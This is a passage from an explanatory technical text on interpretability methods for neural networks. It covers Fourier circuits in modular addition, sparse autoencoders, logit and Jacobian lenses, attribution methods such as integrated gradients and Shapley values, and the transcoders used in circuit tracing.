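Researchers can also display a network's activations as a sum of patterns spread across many neurons, or as words that the model might go on to write. Either display can reveal structure that a grid of individual neurons hides. But both leave out part of the activations, and a display can be readable even if training didn't produce what its labels describe.

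### Hidden structure in a network that adds

The clearest example is a network that does clock arithmetic, in which 9 o'clock plus five hours is 2 o'clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. Its training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those, and after about 10,000 rounds of training it also answered nearly all the others correctly.

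A display of the MLP layer for 60 + 70 would show 512 activations with no visible connection to 60, 70 or 17. Listing the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly would not help much either. The layer has a group of 44 neurons whose responses repeat about every eight numbers, so each responds almost equally to 3, 11, 19 and 27. Someone who saw only that list might call such a neuron polysemantic.

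A Fourier transform, which rewrites a series of values as a sum of waves, makes the pattern clear. Nanda and colleagues ran the network on every pair of numbers and examined how each part varied with the inputs. The network relied on waves of only five frequencies, completing 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 cycles between 0 and 113. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula using one of these frequencies explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. A recording of the network doing one addition can't show this, because the waves appear only across many inputs.

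The network uses the waves to turn addition into rotation. For frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. Multiplying a number by w gives an angle, so every number becomes a position on a circle. To add a and b, the network does the following:

1. The token embeddings supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
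 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up the results for the five frequencies to get a score for c.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, but at the other four frequencies it gets −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five frequencies count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

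Regular waves in the activations don't prove that the network uses them, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. When they replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the five frequencies' sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

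So activations can look arbitrary even when the computation is almost perfectly regular. The regularities may also differ between networks that learn the same task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the transformers in the original work used three to eight frequencies, and later researchers got different circuits by changing the training settings. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the waves in a two-layer network to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training builds on random starting weights that happen to be well placed.

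### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which patterns to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a large collection of recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations f, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

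Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Apart from the fixed offset b_dec, x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the autoencoder, to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the m features, and λ sets its weight. The directions normally have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

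In the earlier superposition example, two neurons represent French, code and poetry, and poetry gives both neurons an activation of 7. An autoencoder with a direction of length 1 for each feature could reconstruct this as 7 units of French plus 7 of code, a total activation of 14, or as 9.9 units of poetry, whose direction lies along the diagonal between the two neurons. The penalty favors the second option because its total activation is lower. The display would therefore show one active feature, "poetry", while a display of neurons would show "French" and "code" both moderately active.

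The penalty can also select the wrong features. If a text contains both French and code, both neurons have an activation of 10. The correct reconstruction has a total activation of 20, but 14.1 units of poetry reproduce the same two activations at a lower penalty. The display would then show poetry in a text that has none. This should be rare if French and code seldom occur together.

Displaying features instead of neurons can make a network's activations easier to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features. One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, while the features included separate ones for legal language, DNA sequences, Hebrew and web requests. A human judge who didn't know which units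 were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

The researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and a larger one divides the activations more finely. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for the word "the", including separate ones for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. Such fine distinctions make more sense as preparation for predicting the next word than as a way of classifying the current one. A feature for "the" in materials science, for example, raised the scores of "magnetic" and "coupling". The number of features depends on the size of the dictionary as well as the contents of the network, so 4,000 features don't mean that the layer holds 4,000 concepts.

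### Features in networks with random weights

If features show what a network has learned, an autoencoder applied to an untrained network should find much less. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on open language models from the Pythia family, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on several random versions:

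- copies in which random numbers replaced all the weights, with the same average and spread as the originals
- copies with random weights everywhere except in the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output
- the models as they were before training began.

They also needed a case where the method should fail, so they used the trained models but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

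The autoencoders used the top-k rule, keeping only the 32 largest feature activations for each token. For the 6.9-billion-weight model, each autoencoder had about 262,000 features. A display built from it would show at most 32 active features per token in each layer, whatever the text and whether or not the network had been trained, so the display's sparsity is not evidence about the network.

Heap and colleagues then had a language model describe 100 random features from each autoencoder. The language model had to judge from a description alone whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. The score was the probability of ranking a correct highlight above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the trained and random versions had similar scores, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions scored lower in the smallest models, and Bricken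 and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers.

A likely reason is that a random network still gives the same token similar activations each time. An autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "magnetic", and a language model can describe that feature perfectly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't increase with depth, so their features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

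This result weakens description scores as evidence of learning, but it doesn't show that the trained network lacks structure. The measure of spread showed a difference that the scores didn't. But spread doesn't directly measure abstraction, because the control with a new vector for every token also had a consistently wide spread. When a display labels an active feature with a single word, it's sensible to assume that an untrained network could have produced a feature just like it. A feature that responds to the same idea in many different words is better evidence of learning.

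### Different seeds, missing activity and simpler methods

Autoencoders also start training from random weights, so two of them can learn different features from the same activations. To compare them, a researcher can match each feature in one dictionary to the feature in the other with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Among 262,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best match would typically have a similarity of about 0.07, so a similarity of 0.5 would be far above chance, though still far from perfect.

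If many features in two dictionaries for the same network have no good match, neither dictionary is the one correct list of the network's features. One may have a single feature for "the" where the other has separate features for "the" in physics and in mathematics, and both may reconstruct the activations equally well. The mismatch can't show that the network's structure is unstable, because the network is the same in both cases. A display would be safer using features that recur in several dictionaries.

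If researchers train the language model itself from two seeds and the features differ, the two networks may really have learned different things, as the GPT-2 models seem to have done at the level of neurons. Bricken and colleagues reported that their features were largely universal between different small models, so features may carry over better than neurons do. But even if two networks did not match at all, each could still be perfectly consistent from one text to the next. To show that a network lacks stable structure, researchers would have to find that patterns measured on one set of texts fail to predict its activations on similar new texts, whether the patterns are in neurons, features or other directions.

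Any feature display also omits the residual, the difference x − x̂ between the real activations and the reconstruction. If x has a length of 10 and the residual has a length of 3, the residual's squared length is 9% of x's. The residual may be noise or may contain something the model needs. In the network that adds, the five frequencies couldn't explain about 5% of the output scores, and removing that part improved the predictions. But when Bağcı and colleagues replaced activations in the image model DINOv2 with an autoencoder's reconstruction, accuracy fell, so the residual contained useful information.

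Researchers often measure the effect of omitting the residual by comparing it with the effect of setting the activations to zero. This can make a reconstruction look better than it is. For example, if a model's average loss is 3.0 nats per token, zeroing a layer raises it to 10.0, and using the reconstruction raises it to 3.35, then the reconstruction increases the loss only 5% as much as zeroing does. But an increase of 0.35 nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 30% less probability, which is a large drop for a language model.

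A dictionary should also do better than simpler methods that use the same activations. In the DINOv2 experiment, splitting individual neurons gave units whose top examples were more alike than those from the best autoencoder. If a researcher already knows what to look for, such as whether a text is in French, a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples, takes much less compute to train. But a probe may find information that the model holds and never uses, and it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. A dictionary's main advantage is that it can find unexpected features, which helps in exploring a network but doesn't guarantee a more accurate account of any one concept.

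### Reading intermediate activations as words

Another kind of display translates the residual stream into the model's own vocabulary. The *logit lens* does this by comparing the stream with the vector for each token, as the model itself does after the last layer, but using the stream vector h_ℓ from an intermediate layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)).

The rows of W_U are the token vectors, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A display can list the few most probable words at each layer while the model generates text.

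The formula assumes that a direction means the same thing halfway through the network as it does at the end. This works fairly well in the late layers, because little changes between them and the output. In the early layers, the listed words often make no sense.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens* to correct for what the remaining layers do. A Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of one vector changes when someone slightly changes each entry of another. The researchers calculated how small changes to the stream at layer ℓ affect the final stream vector, both at the same token position and at later ones. They averaged the results over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

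J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for positions t′ ≥ t,
Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

In a simplified example, the stream has only two entries, and the token vectors are (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "London". At some middle layer the stream is (0, 3). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives London a score of 3 and Paris a score of 0. If the later layers usually move most of the second entry into the first, so that J_ℓ turns (0, 3) into (3, 0.3), the Jacobian lens gives Paris 3 and London 0.3. The logit lens shows the wrong city because it compares the stream with the token vectors without accounting for what the later layers do.

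The Jacobian for a single prompt depends on how the model is using a concept in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts instead shows which words a vector tends to make the model more likely to write at some point, so a word at the top of the list may not be the next word, or appear in the answer at all.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of 50 similar questions. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5, following the steps of the calculation within a single forward pass.

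An older alternative, the *tuned lens*, also has one matrix per layer, but each is trained to match the model's final predictions. According to Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, it tends to skip to the answer, which for the spider question would mean showing "8" without the step that led to it. They found the plain logit lens more useful than the tuned lens for seeing such steps, but less reliable than the Jacobian lens, especially in earlier layers.

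### Anticipating a change of topic

People who list animals from memory tend to name several of one kind, such as farm animals, and then switch to another. Language models produce similar lists. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models* (September 2026), Leckie, Todd and Foster looked for signs of the switch before it happened. They had five open models with 2 to 9 billion weights write 100 lists each, and applied the Jacobian lens to the four that had one available. They counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it.

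Leckie and colleagues counted how many of the lens's 25 highest-ranked words were animals from the current category that the model hadn't named yet. As this count fell, the model became more likely to switch categories. In three of the four models, the count predicted switches better than the number of unnamed animals left in the whole category, so the lens provided information that a reader couldn't get from the model's list alone.

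Words for the coming category also became more active, such as "water" before a run of sea animals. Part of this rise might reflect the next animal instead of the category. Related words probably have similar lens directions, so "water" could become more active as a side effect when the model is about to write "dolphin". Comparing the activity of "water" just before "dolphin" with that of other words equally close to "dolphin" would help separate the two explanations.

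Words for other categories also rose, though less, and then fell sharply at the switch. A viewer would therefore need to compare several categories, because "water" could also rise before a switch to pets. The reported curves are averages over many lists, and individual lists will be noisier.

Leckie and colleagues then looked for a general sign of switching that didn't depend on the category. They trained a classifier on the residual stream just before each new animal and tested it on categories it had not seen. In Gemma-2-9B, the classifier ranked a position before a switch above one without a switch 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is useful evidence of anticipation, but the classifier would still miss many individual switches.

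The direction also affected the lists. Adding it to the residual stream at layer 26 of Gemma-2-9B raised the share of switches from 29% to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 7%. In every model, the effect at the most effective layers was clearly different from that of random directions of the same size. Part of the drop may come from repetition, since the printed example of a list with few switches names cows, pigs and goats several times. The models are small and the task is narrow, so it is unclear whether similar signals precede a change of topic in ordinary conversation.

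### What the lenses miss

The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate, so it can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without indicating that the spider has eight legs. Some lists are unintelligible, including most of those from roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to detect what is there.

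A word's presence in the lens's list may also have little to do with memory of the text. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens already showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it showed many animals that the text had not yet mentioned. The model seemed to be representing the category through its members. If a display shows "whale" at that point, it would be a mistake to conclude that the model has read the word or is about to write it.

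The lens does not capture most of the stream's activity. At any one time, only about 25 lens directions are meaningfully active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. This small part can still have a large effect. In a test with 90 two-step questions, the researchers split the activation pattern for the unspoken concept, such as the spider, into a part the lens could express and a remainder. The first part held only about 10–15% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it for that of another concept changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder.

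But models can also use information without the lens showing it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages with different tasks and checked whether the relevant word or number appeared in the lens. They then swapped it for another, such as "Spanish" for "French", and looked at the model's answer.

| Information | Task | Visible in the lens | Exchange changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the passage | Name the language | Yes | Yes |
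| Language of the passage | Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Language of the passage | Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Length of the lines | State the length | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the lines | Continue with lines of the same length | No | No |

The pattern was consistent, though the language tasks used only eight passages and the line-length tasks only 11. When the model continued a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish", yet the exchange didn't stop the model from writing Spanish. When it continued a passage with even lines, it broke them at about the right place although the lens showed no number. The model must have been tracking the length in a form that the lens doesn't translate.

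## Measuring how much each input or unit contributed to an output

A word can appear in the Jacobian lens without affecting what the model writes next, just as a neuron can be active without contributing to the output. An *attribution* method tries to measure contribution by crediting part of the output to each input or unit. A display can show the resulting numbers instead of the activations.

Contribution scores are more informative than activations, but they depend on the method used to calculate them. One widely used method can show that a unit contributed to an output while another shows no contribution at all. Some of these methods also don't reliably predict what would happen if the unit's activation changed.

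### Four ways to calculate a contribution

Let S be the output of interest, such as the score for "Paris", and let x be a list of numbers that S depends on, such as pixels, token embeddings or one layer's activations. The *gradient* is the rate at which S changes when someone makes a tiny change to one entry of x:

gradientᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ.

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every entry. But they measure sensitivity, and they take no account of how large xᵢ is. *Gradient times activation* (or "gradient times input", if x is the input) multiplies the two:

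xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ.

In the first section's example with four neurons, the output was a weighted sum of the activations, so each neuron's gradient was its output weight. Gradient times activation therefore gives exactly the contributions in that section's table: 0, 3, 8 and −8.

Most networks aren't plain sums, and a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current activations. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, covers a wider range. The user chooses a baseline x′ to represent the absence of a signal, moves in a straight line from x′ to x, and averages the gradients along the way:

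IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Usually, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough. The attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called *completeness*, so it's easy to check whether the calculation used enough points. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends the method to neurons inside the network.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* divides the output score among the units that feed the output, according to how much each one supplied. It then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and continues back to the input. Different versions of the method use different rules for dividing the shares. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports that a common version gives the same result as gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias terms.

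### Two units that can replace each other

The methods disagree when an output levels off. Take an output equal to the smaller of 1 and the sum of two units, both with an activation of 1:

S = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1.

The sum is 2, so the output is 1 and stays there if either activation changes slightly. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so is gradient times activation for each unit. Removing one unit lowers the sum to 1, but the output is still 1. Removing both units lowers the output to 0.

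Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero raises both activations together from 0 to 1. Each gradient is 1 over the first half of this path, where the activations sum to less than 1, and 0 over the second half. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5, so each unit's contribution is 0.5.

The result of relevance propagation depends on how the network is wired. Suppose units a and b both have an activation of 1. A network could calculate this output as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). The ReLU's value is 0, so no relevance reaches the units. Another network could calculate it as ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1), which gives the same output as long as the activations aren't negative. Its two ReLUs contribute 2 and −1 to the output. A rule that ignores fixed offsets splits these equally between the units, so each unit receives 1 and −0.5, or 0.5 in total.

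| Measure | Unit a | Unit b |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in output when removed alone | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relevance propagation | 0 or 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues consider an attribution method defective if it gives different attributions to two networks that produce the same output for every input. Integrated gradients avoids this. But internal differences between such networks may be worth showing to someone who wants to see which parts of a network are in use.

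The zeros in the table are correct, because a small change to either unit has no effect and neither unit is necessary while the other remains. Integrated gradients divides up a different quantity, the difference in output between having both units and having neither.

There is also more than one reasonable way to divide that gap. *Shapley values* add the units one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change each unit makes. If the output is the smaller of two activations, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero, Shapley values credit each unit with 0.5. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the unit with the smaller activation. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers seems "somewhat subjective".

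### Choosing the baseline

Suppose that units a and b each have an average activation of 0.5 over ordinary text, and that these averages are used as the baseline. The output at this baseline is already 1, so there is no rise to attribute and integrated gradients gives both units 0. With the zero baseline, it gives each unit 0.5 because the output rises from 0 to 1. A display of attributions is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the baseline.

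For images, the usual baseline is a black image. The formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a black pixel always gets a score of zero, even if the model recognises a crow by its black colour. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any real token. They argue that this baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

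They also recommend checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero. A near-zero score isn't enough, because someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions for a picture of an elephant would partly reflect the microscope.

### Testing attributions with random weights

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a large network, which makes attribution methods hard to check. Adebayo and colleagues showed that judging a method by whether its results look sensible can be misleading. They studied *saliency maps*, which colour each pixel according to its attribution, for several image classifiers. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input until the whole network was random, and compared the maps before and after.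 A map that reflects what the network learned should change substantially.

| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed |
| GradCAM (uses gradients at the last convolutional layer) | Changed |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object's outline remained visible |
| Guided backpropagation; Guided GradCAM | Almost no change |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU. It produces attractive maps, but in this test they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained network.

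In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels with more than 95% accuracy. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and the digit was also visible in the integrated gradients maps.

The outlines survive in integrated gradients and gradient times input because both methods multiply by the input. Where the background is zero, the attribution is zero, whatever the network has learned. Displaying neurons by gradient times activation has the same weakness. If 90% of a ReLU layer's activations are zero, 90% of the display will stay dark even if the gradients are random. One could test for this by keeping the layer's recorded activations, randomising the weights of the later layers, and measuring how much of the display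 changes.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images could explain some of the failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so maps for trained and random networks might both be correct to highlight it. They made pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a rectangle or circle, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object in each case, and its maps differed from those for a random network. It also passed a test with pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label.

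So guided backpropagation's maps can depend on what a network has learned, at least on these small, specially designed tasks. But Yona and Greenfeld's results don't make the maps trustworthy on ordinary photographs, where they barely changed when the network's weights were randomized. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that this random-weight test may be too easy to pass to help researchers choose between methods.

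*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to randomising the weights, though the results depend on how this is done. The test is still used. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) includes it in a review of the field, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier. Passing the test shows only that the attributions depend on the weights, not that they're correct.

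### A limit on what attributions can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that inferring an input's effect from its attribution can be no better than guessing. People often make this inference, reading a positive attribution as a sign that increasing the input would raise the output, and a zero as a sign that the input doesn't matter. In a study of clinical trials, for example, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

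A case with one input shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and compare two models:

- Model A's output always equals its input.
- Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, reaching 1 when the input is 1.

Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But increasing the input slightly would raise model A's output and lower model B's. The attributions don't show this difference because they also depend on how each model behaves far from the actual input.

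The theorem generalises this under four conditions:

- The method is complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, satisfy both requirements.
- The model could be any member of a large family that includes functions made of straight pieces, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do.
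- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest.
- The user has no other information about the model.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether increasing an input would raise or lower the output. Any rule for deciding this has one guaranteed success rate on models where the output would rise and another on models where it would fall. By the theorem, these two rates can't add up to more than 100%, which is the total a coin toss achieves.

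The proof relies on worst-case models that training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

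The theorem is compatible with using integrated gradients to account for the difference between an output and a baseline. It doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is reliable for sufficiently small changes. The theorem concerns inputs, but one can treat a layer's activations as the input to the layers above, so attributions for neurons should have the same limitation.

The alternative is to run the model many times on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten inputs and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs do. About 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

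Attributions can still suggest what to investigate. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that analyses molecules, several atoms got identical attributions although they had different neighbours. This led them to find a design flaw that kept the network from fully combining information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### Following contributions through generated text

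A language model takes in the tokens it has already written, so part of a prompt can affect the answer through the text the model writes before it. Suppose the prompt is a word problem in which Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2 pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". The number of boxes affects the answer mostly through the 12, so a method that measures only the prompt's direct effect on the answer will underestimate its contribution.

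Walker and Ewetz (2025) address this in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. Their graph links pieces of text, unlike the graphs of the same name that link features inside a network. The method, CAGE, has three steps:

1. Use any attribution method to credit each generated token to all the tokens before it, including those the model wrote itself.
2. Set negative credits to zero and rescale the rest, so that the credits for each generated token add up to 1. Store them in a matrix A.
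3. Add up the influence along every route: A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

Here A contains the direct influences, A² the routes through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum ends because tokens can influence only later tokens. With made-up credits for Ann's pens, treating each sentence or step as one unit, it works like this:

| | "3 boxes of 4 pens" | "gives away 2" | "3 × 4 = 12" |
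|---|---|---|---|
| Credits for "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Direct credits for "12 − 2 = 10" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total for the prompt after chaining | 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 | – |

Without chaining, the boxes get a quarter as much credit as the pens given away. With chaining, they get slightly more. Setting negative credits to zero keeps the totals stable but hides any text that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

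They tested CAGE with *deletion tests*, which remove the parts of the prompt with the most credit first and measure how quickly the probability of the original answer falls. The score is the area under the probability curve, so lower is better. The tests covered five attribution methods, four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and three sets of questions. Chaining improved the score in all 120 comparisons, by 11% to 16% on average depending on the group of tests, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.185 to 0.184. The "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract comes from a separate measure of how evenly credit is spread across the relevant sentences of a mathematics problem. Methods that spread credit evenly score better on this measure, whether or not the model relied on the sentences equally.

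*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that take both images and text. Its method, VTRACE, also adds up all the routes through the generated text. In one example, the relevant image patch, which showed an officer's cap, ranked 164th of 176 by direct attribution, 51st by the strongest route alone, and 2nd when VTRACE added up all the routes.

VTRACE also corrects for a tendency to give text more credit than images. It hides the whole image, the whole text, or both, and measures how much less probable the response becomes. It then uses these measurements to rescale the image scores.

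Yuan and colleagues used deletion tests and also *insertion tests*, which start with the input hidden, restore the highest-ranked parts first, and measure how quickly the response becomes probable again. On six sets of visual questions, in tests covering both images and text, VTRACE lowered the average deletion score by 18.0% and raised the average insertion score by 7.1% compared with the best of seven other methods. Part of this advantage may come from the rescaling, which relies on the same kind of measurement as the tests, but that part is probably small. Removing the rescaling lowered the insertion score only from 0.610 to 0.602, while removing the indirect routes lowered it to 0.470.

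### Why deletion and insertion scores can mislead

Deletion tests remove parts cumulatively, so they can detect pairs like units a and b, which look unimportant when removed one at a time. But the tests also create inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. For example, Walker and Ewetz replaced sentences with markers that normally signal the end of a text. If the answer then becomes less probable, the cause may be the missing information or the unusual prompt.

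In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out this problem with altered images. They could not think of a test that separated the effects of unnatural inputs from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they turned to formal requirements such as completeness. But the impossibility theorem shows that a method can meet those requirements and still be a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

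Removing the same number of random sentences would help show how much of the drop comes from the editing itself. Walker and Ewetz instead compare each method with and without chaining, which is good evidence that chaining improves the ranking but doesn't show how far either version is above chance. One could also replace the deleted words with plausible ones from a second language model, as the ReAGent method does. This makes the prompt more natural, but it can introduce new information. For example, changing "3 boxes" to "5 boxes" tests how the model responds to a different number rather than a missing one.

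Deletion tests on long answers can also miss a token's dependence on the deleted text, because the token may depend on it through earlier steps that the test leaves in place. Yuan and colleagues measure the probability of each token in the original response given the altered input and all the earlier tokens of that response. In the example with the pens, the model could easily predict "10" even after the test deleted the whole prompt, because "12 − 2 =" would still be in its context. The score would fall mainly at the tokens where the model first used the prompt.

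## Drawing the connections between active features

The attribution methods covered so far credit each unit with a share of the output, but they don't show how the units affect one another. *Circuit tracing* estimates these effects for a single prompt and draws them as an *attribution graph*. Most of the graph's nodes are active features, and each edge between two features represents an estimate of how much one raised or lowered the other.

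Such a graph can reveal intermediate steps that the model never writes down. Researchers have confirmed some of these steps by changing the features and checking how the answer changed. But Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Transcoders as substitutes for MLP layers

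A sparse autoencoder can list the features present before and after an MLP layer, but it doesn't show how the earlier features produced the later ones. A feature usually involves many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. The effect of one feature on another therefore depends on what else is in the text.

A *transcoder* avoids this problem. It calculates feature activations f from the MLP layer's input x in the same way as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the layer's output instead of reproducing x:

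predicted MLP output = W_dec f + b_dec.

A feature's row of the encoder matrix W_enc is the direction it responds to, and its column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction it adds to the residual stream. If feature A affects a later feature B only through the residual stream, the strength of their connection is the dot product of A's output direction and B's input direction. Apart from rescaling by layer normalisation, this strength is the same for every text, like a weight between two neurons.

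*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature takes its input at one layer but can add to the predicted outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later layers. This makes the graphs simpler, because one feature can replace similar features that might otherwise be needed in several layers. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, has up to 30 million features.

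The substitute's output often differs from the original model's. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer language model with their largest transcoder, the most probable next token stayed the same for 50% of the test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions. Even so, a substitute that differs this often can't be used to explain the original model's answers without some correction.

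### From one prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute separately for each prompt. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its rescaling factors, and the input and output of every MLP layer.
2. Apply the transcoder to the recorded inputs and keep the active features, of which there are around a hundred at each token position.
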